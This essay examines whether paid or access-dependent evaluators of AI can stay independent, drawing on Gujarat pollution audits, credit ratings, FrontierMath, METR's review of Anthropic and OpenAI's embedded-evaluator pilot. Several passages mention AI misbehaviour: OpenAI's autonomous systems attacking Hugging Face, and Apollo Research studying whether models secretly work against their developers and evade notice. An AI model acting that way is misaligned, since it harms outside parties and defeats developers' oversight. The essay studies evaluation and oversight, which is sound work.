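Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

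Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. In interviews, auditors and plant representatives said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to new rules and left the rest to hire auditors as before. Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor's pay came from a central pool and was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually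 within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy in these back-checks: the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it, but the back-checks found 59% above the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

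Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants under the new rules. This is the most telling result for the developer-pays model, because the auditors' training and character were the same in both groups of plants, so more honest auditors can't explain the difference.

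The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The fall was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Accurate reports had consequences here because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

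It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, since the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. A higher fee achieves little if the plant can still pay for a favourable report on the side. Back-checks are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in work. A randomly assigned auditor will not take measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

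When pay began to depend on accuracy, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations, as one would expect if the bonuses mattered. But this compares one year with the next, and something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at plants under the old rules also reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, which suggests that the fear of detection had its own effect.

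Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and the analogy with AI is weakest on the back-checks. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. But repeating a sepsis alarm's test on the same patients would not show whether they were the right patients to test it on, or whether the 30 late alarms should have counted as successes. An AI evaluator could help the client through such choices while reporting every number correctly.

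### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to buy the ratings, but since the early 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to thousands of securities backed by American mortgages. The US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that grade. Banks could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the one they chose. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required banks to pay up front.

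There is decent evidence that charging borrowers raised their bond ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers a few years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher during that period, and that the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged borrowers. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison between an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors, in which the ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite a study that found one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team.

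It is less clear that payment caused the disaster. Issuers had paid for ratings of corporate bonds for more than thirty years without a comparable failure. The agencies badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, but so did many banks that were risking their own money. Payment probably made the agencies less willing to question convenient assumptions, but an agency paid by investors could have made some of the same mistakes.

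### Evaluators that also sell training data

Some companies that evaluate AI models also sell other products to the models' developers. Scale AI, for example, has sold human-written training data to developers while publishing rankings of their models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point out that such a company has an incentive to design tests that suit its customers' models. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

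The two researchers also tested whether this arrangement could bias a ranking even if everyone acted in good faith. They simulated two data companies, using the AI model GPT-4o as the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. Each staff wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. Both staffs then judged the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged them and 39% when Claude did. The change of judge moved that copy's score by 44 points on Chatbot Arena's scale.

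An evaluator can therefore favour its customers' models because those models learned its preferences. But AI models are known to prefer text like their own, and human graders may show less of this bias. Bansal and Maini also report seeing no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings, so the experiment demonstrates only a risk. Scale AI's position became more awkward in June 2025, when Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company.

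Evaluators that also sell advice have a related conflict of interest. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it is now reviewing. In an adverse report, the evaluator would be criticizing its own work, and a fixed fee for the evaluation would not remove that conflict.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

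A developer can also fund the creation of a test that it then runs itself. The best-known example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch publicly acknowledged only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the work, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the relationship until around the time of o3's launch, and admitted that Epoch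 should have pushed harder for permission to tell its contributors.

OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train its models on the problems.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. But that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, the earlier test may have used much more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between the two scores.

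The withheld solutions are a useful but limited safeguard. With only 50 problems, a model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from about 13% to 37% by chance. Comparing scores on these problems with scores on the rest would expose a model that had memorised most of the other answers, but could easily miss one that had gained only a few points from memorisation.

The late disclosure also meant that readers in December could not consider OpenAI's access when they judged the score, and that the mathematicians had no chance to decide whether they wanted to help OpenAI.

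### The pymetrics audit

The American company pymetrics sold employers a set of computer games for screening job applicants. A model compared each applicant's play with that of the employer's successful staff. Computer scientists at Northeastern University audited the system and published the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). The paper disclosed that pymetrics had paid for the audit and that some of the company's employees were co-authors.

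The auditors examined pymetrics' code and data to see whether its safeguards against discrimination worked as the company claimed. The main standard was the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law under which the lowest selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest. For example, if 50 of every 100 men pass, at least 40 of every 100 women should pass. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had implemented the safeguards properly.

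Access to source code made the audit more thorough than one outsiders could have run. But it did not test whether the games predict job performance. A system that picked applicants at random would also generally satisfy the four-fifths rule, but it would be useless to employers and arbitrary towards applicants. An employer who read only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit could easily have missed this limitation.

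Nothing suggests that the payment changed the auditors' answer. It more likely influenced which question they were asked, since a company will rarely pay someone to investigate whether its product is worth buying. New York City has since made bias audits of automated hiring tools compulsory, so someone has to decide what counts as an independent auditor.

### The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories

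The Coalition for Health AI is an American non-profit whose members include large hospital systems such as the Mayo Clinic and Duke, and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. Its leaders wanted a national network of assurance laboratories that would test medical AI before hospitals used it. Shah, Halamka and colleagues described the plan in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), and two of the co-authors were federal health officials.

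Teaching hospitals were obvious candidates to run the laboratories because they have the patient records and clinical expertise. But some also develop AI, invest in companies that do, or work closely with the coalition's technology members. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress questioned the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, about its relationship with the coalition. They worried that established institutions could control whether smaller competitors reached the market.

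This conflict could bias the evaluator for or against the developer. A hospital paid to test a developer's sepsis alarm may be lenient because it wants more work from the developer. If the hospital also sells its own alarm, it may be too harsh. These biases would not reliably cancel out, and the developer could choose the evaluator it is friendliest with.

The coalition drafted certification rules that would require laboratories to disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure would help a hospital that reads the report, but would do less for a small developer that had to be tested by a rival. The critics had a plausible argument about incentives, but no body of verdicts from working laboratories to support it.

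### Accenture and Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that embedded evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would test its models and their safeguards. The evaluators, who work for Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, are to have access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

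The two companies already did a lot of business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group nine months earlier, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales.

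Accenture is big enough to survive a quarrel with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture also has other AI partners, including OpenAI, with which it had announced a similar partnership days before the 2025 Anthropic deal (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). But Faculty's managers, like the partners who run client accounts at accounting firms, have more to lose from an adverse report than Accenture as a whole does.

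Being a customer could also make Accenture a stricter evaluator. Its staff use Claude every day, and Accenture would suffer if the model leaked a client's data or damaged its software. That gives it a good reason to look for such faults, but not much reason to look for risks that would fall mainly on the public.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer and to accept no payment that depended on their findings. Accenture fails the first condition. Some signatories lead evaluation organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work, though that doesn't make the condition unreasonable.

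Anthropic has largely conceded that developers should not pay their own evaluators. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says the money should come from a pool or from government, neither of which is available yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets that standard if dependence means being unable to survive without Anthropic, but probably not if it means standing to lose a valuable relationship over an adverse report.

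### Can anything keep a paid evaluator honest?

Defenders of the developer-pays model argue that an evaluator depends on its reputation. One exposed failure can cost it every client, as happened to Arthur Andersen after Enron. That threat works if clients want a report that readers will believe. In Gujarat, many wanted a cheap report that kept the regulator away, so auditors gained from being known as lenient. The rating agencies had spent decades building their reputations before 2008, and they kept most of their business afterwards because borrowers still needed ratings. Reputation is therefore most likely to restrain an AI evaluator when hospitals or insurers can compare its past verdicts with how the systems later performed, and can refuse its reports if the record is bad.

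Desai puts more weight on professional standards, and proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent reviews of their work. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of AI, so it would benefit if developers had to buy them, but the proposals address a real gap. The White House accord that six large AI companies have signed calls for outside auditors or evaluators without defining who qualifies or what independence requires. Clear criteria would also leave an evaluator less room to interpret results in the client's favour.

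Standards alone did little to make audits accurate in Gujarat, where auditors already had to hold qualifications and rotate between clients. The same auditors became more accurate when the researchers changed how they were assigned and paid and began checking their readings. This supports Desai's call for independent review more than it supports accreditation, unless the accrediting body repeats some of the tests itself.

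Legal liability raises the penalty L in the formula, sometimes substantially. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle American government claims about its ratings before the crisis. But the settlement came seven years after the crash, when many of the people who had issued the ratings had presumably collected their bonuses and left. A patient harmed by a sepsis alarm would also have to connect the injury to a laboratory they had never dealt with. Liability has little effect unless detection is reasonably likely, and many AI evaluators are too small to pay large damages.

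The best argument at present for letting developers choose and pay their evaluators is the lack of other funds. Testing a frontier model takes expensive staff and computing, and Anthropic is right that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The Gujarat experiment did not solve this problem either, because its central pool was money the researchers had raised for the study. An outside evaluation that the developer pays for will often be better than none, particularly if it gives outsiders access they would not otherwise get.

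An evaluation paid for by the developer is not always better than none. Gujarat's regulator thought the old pollution audits were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review, so the plants were paying for reports that did almost nothing to reduce pollution. A hospital that skips its own trial of a sepsis alarm because a laboratory paid by the developer has approved it could be worse off than if it had no report. Scarce funding can justify accepting the developer's money for now, but the money may still influence the evaluation.

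## Is an unpaid evaluator independent if the developer controls access and publication?

Refusing a fee removes one conflict of interest but can leave another, because even an evaluator that judges independently may depend on the developer for evidence and for permission to publish. Evaluating a frontier model properly requires things that only the developer has, such as unreleased versions of the model, records of its training and staff who can explain them. The developer may also decide how much of the report the public can read.

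### How access can work like money

The laboratory that tested the hypothetical sepsis alarm stood to lose a million dollars of future profit if it reported honestly. An unpaid evaluator risks losing future access, which is harder to value in dollars but may matter more. A laboratory can look for another client, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an organisation that exists to study those models needs their cooperation.

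METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter use. METR says it uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Evaluators can't buy access to an unreleased model, though they could buy tokens for a released one like any other customer.

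Control of access can also distort a finding without influencing the evaluator. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks that a company's staff give it, but in only 0.2% of the tasks from one careful team. An evaluator who reads 200 records chosen at random from the whole company has a 98% chance of finding at least one case of misbehaviour. If the company supplies 200 records from the careful team instead, the chance falls to 33%. An evaluator who reads every record closely and wants nothing from the company could then truthfully report finding no problems.

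There is some evidence that an unpaid evaluator will criticise a developer it depends on. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report which had concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

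Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR wrote an updated review. It published both reviews and told readers to refer to the original. If evaluators published only their updated reviews, a developer could privately fix the faults they found, and nobody else would know how weak the first version of its report had been.

METR did not lose its access over the criticism, and in October Anthropic began giving a METR team much deeper access than before. But Anthropic had publicly committed to outside evaluation by then, and dropping a well-known critic would have been embarrassing. A small, little-known evaluator would have less protection against losing access.

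### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI models. If so, each model could help build the next one sooner, and dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts how METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no fee, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

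According to Park's detailed Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), the METR team worked on Anthropic's devices and had to request each piece of information because it could not browse the company's systems freely. METR got more than it expected, but Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the material too sensitive. The contract also provided for a check on how Anthropic allocates its computing power, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

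METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on 22 October and published a shorter version on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

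Anthropic had a contractual right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from helping rival developers speed up.

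METR had a right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

The remaining evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. The main public measurement is an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's own estimate of about two also draws on the redacted evidence, much of which it thought had several plausible interpretations. Readers who don't trust METR's judgment are left with a range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR acknowledged that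 readers had to rely on its judgment more than was desirable.

Dropping the check on computing power may not have changed the answer, since METR was already confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It still sets a worrying precedent because a developer that can narrow an evaluation halfway through could remove the part that is going badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an innocent change of plan.

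### What a redaction right does to a report

METR had worked under stricter terms before, when Anthropic could veto publication of a review that appeared on 20 October or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it discloses.

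Anthropic made many redactions to the acceleration study but none to the October review, where it had the most power to redact. This is probably because the October reviewers had read a single internal report, while the team studying acceleration had seen some of the company's most valuable secrets. The number of redactions therefore depends as much on how deep the access was as on how defensive the developer is.

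A developer's right to veto publication is worse than a right to redact, even if the developer never uses it. A vetoed review may leave no trace, so someone who reads a favourable review can't know whether the developer suppressed an unfavourable one. The same problem arises when a company hires three laboratories and publishes only one report.

An evaluator's right to report redactions matters even when there are none. Without that right, readers have to wonder whether something important was removed from any report. An evaluator that has it can state that nothing important is missing, and readers who trust the evaluator have reason to believe the statement. Because readers depend on that trust, anything that could bias the evaluator matters more, such as a job offer, shares in the developer or a donor's wishes.

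### Two versions of a risk report

METR also found that what Anthropic had told the public differed from what it had written privately. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR had read a private version of the same report. In that version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

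A small difference in wording matters here because Anthropic had set a warning threshold at a twofold speed-up in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. From the public version, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

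In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Anthropic could fairly say in public that it had not reached two, because its best estimate was a little below two and probably too high. But its statement left out its own doubt about whether it had crossed a line it had promised to watch. Choosing what to report here is a bit like choosing whether to count the 30 late sepsis alarms as successes, since either version is defensible but they leave very different impressions.

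It is hard to say which conclusion would have served Anthropic's interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might have attracted investors but alarmed regulators. Cotra notes that in the week of METR's publication, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The episode is good evidence that deep access is valuable, because outsiders who had only the public report could not have known that Anthropic was less sure in private. The episode also suggests that Anthropic used its redaction right with some restraint, since it apparently could have removed the private wording as non-public information.

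### What Altman promised and what OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises or systems and have access that the public lacks. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because its autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

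Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six METR staff in October, in an arrangement separate from the assessment of its research. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and it pays Accenture.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anybody would notice.
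- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. It can set its own priorities within that run and the access agreed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a study of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
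- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent evaluation. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire still has something to gain from OpenAI's goodwill, because OpenAI may want to buy it again.

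### The terms in detail

Under the agreement described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle secret models, but it could also let a company exclude people it expects to be difficult.

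Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This should discourage selective access like that in the example of the careful team, because a developer that keeps refusing the obvious records will have to explain why.

OpenAI gets the report before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control and may say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

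The rule is stricter for unreleased models. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its users and the released models did not, its public report could include only the finding about the released models.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

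Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells its staff in conversation on that person's word alone. If an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a safety monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo must either establish this independently, perhaps from system logs, or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that an employee may be mistaken or speak carelessly, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

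OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. This clause protects findings better than the evidence for them, because most damaging findings about a model's training will rest on confidential records, which OpenAI would often have legitimate grounds to remove.

The table compares the pilot with METR's assessment of Anthropic from August to October.

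| Term | METR's assessment of Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people for four months (Apollo); six weeks (Transluce) |
| Payment | No fee; free tokens | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Access to material | METR requested each item; Anthropic refused a few | Agreed models and records; Transluce can request more |
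| Contact with employees | About 15 interviews | Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Redactions | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
| Unreleased models | METR saw their test scores and published an overall trend | Transluce can test at least one but not publish the results |
| Right to report restrictions | Yes | Yes, for Apollo and Transluce |
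| Compared with "employee-like access" | More limited, because METR could not look for itself | "Not comparable", according to Transluce |

### Do these terms make the findings conditional?

Critics complain that an evaluator can only reach conclusions that the developer's limits allow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator who has to request each document needs to know that it exists, and casual conversation is one of the main ways to find out.

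If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This will probably deter employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

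Some of the evaluators share the critics' doubts. Before the pilot, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a developer's decisions. Apollo then joined a pilot whose terms, by its own account, did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the task as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

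Seeing only part of the training is a serious limitation for Apollo, which wants to know whether a model is working against its developers. If Apollo finds that it is, the finding will stand however narrow the access was. If it finds nothing, the result will apply only to the part of the training Apollo saw, though a developer may be tempted to present it as a general assurance.

The evaluators accept such terms because they think the alternative is worse. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures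 as much as on the model. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

This argument that evaluators need access inside the developer is persuasive, and METR's discovery of the private risk report supports it. But it also makes the ban on publishing results about internal models look worse, because if the greatest dangers arise before release, Transluce is not allowed to tell the public what it finds out about the models that matter most.

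Evaluators also argue that publishing the terms lets readers discount the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publish them "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Outsiders know about the limits on Apollo's work largely because Apollo was free to describe them. But readers who know that evidence is missing still have to guess how it would change the findings. They can learn from METR's notice that most of the best evidence is gone, but not whether to raise or lower the estimate of two.

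Developers say the restrictions protect security and trade secrets. Anthropic says some of its information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The two reasons overlap, because a training method that helps a competitor could also speed up the development of dangerous models elsewhere. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

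These are good reasons to keep some evidence out of a public report, but weaker reasons to restrict whom an evaluator may talk to once the company has screened the evaluator and supplied the laptop. Every extra person who knows a secret adds some risk, but OpenAI already accepts that risk for its own employees. Altman seemed to recognise this when he promised "employee-like access".

A developer could also make its redactions more credible by letting someone else check them. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly does this, because the Safety and Security Committee will see the full findings and could object if OpenAI removed something only because it was embarrassing. However, the committee belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI, and readers would have to trust its independence without seeing the full findings themselves.

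## What pressures do regulators and certification bodies face?

A public regulator doesn't need a developer's permission to see evidence or announce a decision, and a company that dislikes the decision can't hire a friendlier regulator. But regulators often get much of their money and many of their experts from the industry they oversee, and some let the industry do part of the checking. Many also belong to governments that have their own reasons to want AI to succeed.

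### Manufacturers' fees

Under a 2002 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges medical-device manufacturers fees for reviewing their products. These fees covered 11% of the cost of device reviews in 2003 and 44% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). In fiscal year 2025 they covered 60%, or $410 million (FDA's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report*).

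The FDA's fee system differs from the developer-pays model because the manufacturer can't choose its reviewer and pays the same fee whatever the decision. The FDA also pools the fees, and about two-thirds of the money comes from annual registrations rather than applications. The agency therefore loses almost no revenue when a reviewer rejects a product such as a sepsis alarm.

In return for its fees, though, the industry gets a say in how quickly the FDA makes decisions, which the two negotiate every five years. The most common type of application is the 510(k), and the FDA received 4,151 of them in 2025. Under the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032, it would decide 95% of these within 90 days, not counting time companies spend answering its questions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A second goal counts every calendar day, and that average would have to fall from 128 days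 to 112 by 2032, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). Speed can also earn the agency money. The FDA could raise an extra $17.3 million in fees in 2025 because it gave companies written feedback on time in 2023.

The agreement has no equivalent goals for getting decisions right. The Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund, a patient group, had asked for measures of safety, effectiveness and the quality of reviews, and was disappointed to find none in the draft. But manufacturers would get new ways to give the FDA feedback. The agency would survey companies that receive letters listing the faults in their applications, and each year manufacturers would send it a ranked list of areas where they want more consistent reviews. Companies have a fair complaint if two reviewers treat the same evidence differently, but a reviewer who knows that the applicant will rate the letter may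 ask for slightly less evidence.

The FDA's authority to collect device fees expires on 30 September 2027. The agency negotiated the renewal with two industry associations from October 2025 to March 2026, and consulted patients, doctors and academics separately each month. It published the draft in July 2026 and must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027. Congress has generally accepted such agreements unchanged, partly because the FDA could hardly operate without the fees. In November 2026 an FDA official did not expect the midterm elections to affect the renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

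The best argument for the fees is that slow reviews also harm patients. AdvaMed, one of the two associations, argues that the agreement will help patients get new technology promptly. By law, the FDA may collect the fees only if public funding stays above a set minimum, so Congress cannot just replace public money with fees. Without the fees, the FDA would probably have fewer reviewers, because Congress would not have to make up the difference.

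The FDA credits user fees with dramatically shortening reviews, but the Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* found that review times had been falling before the fees and rose slightly under later versions of the law. The Mercatus Center generally favours lighter regulation.

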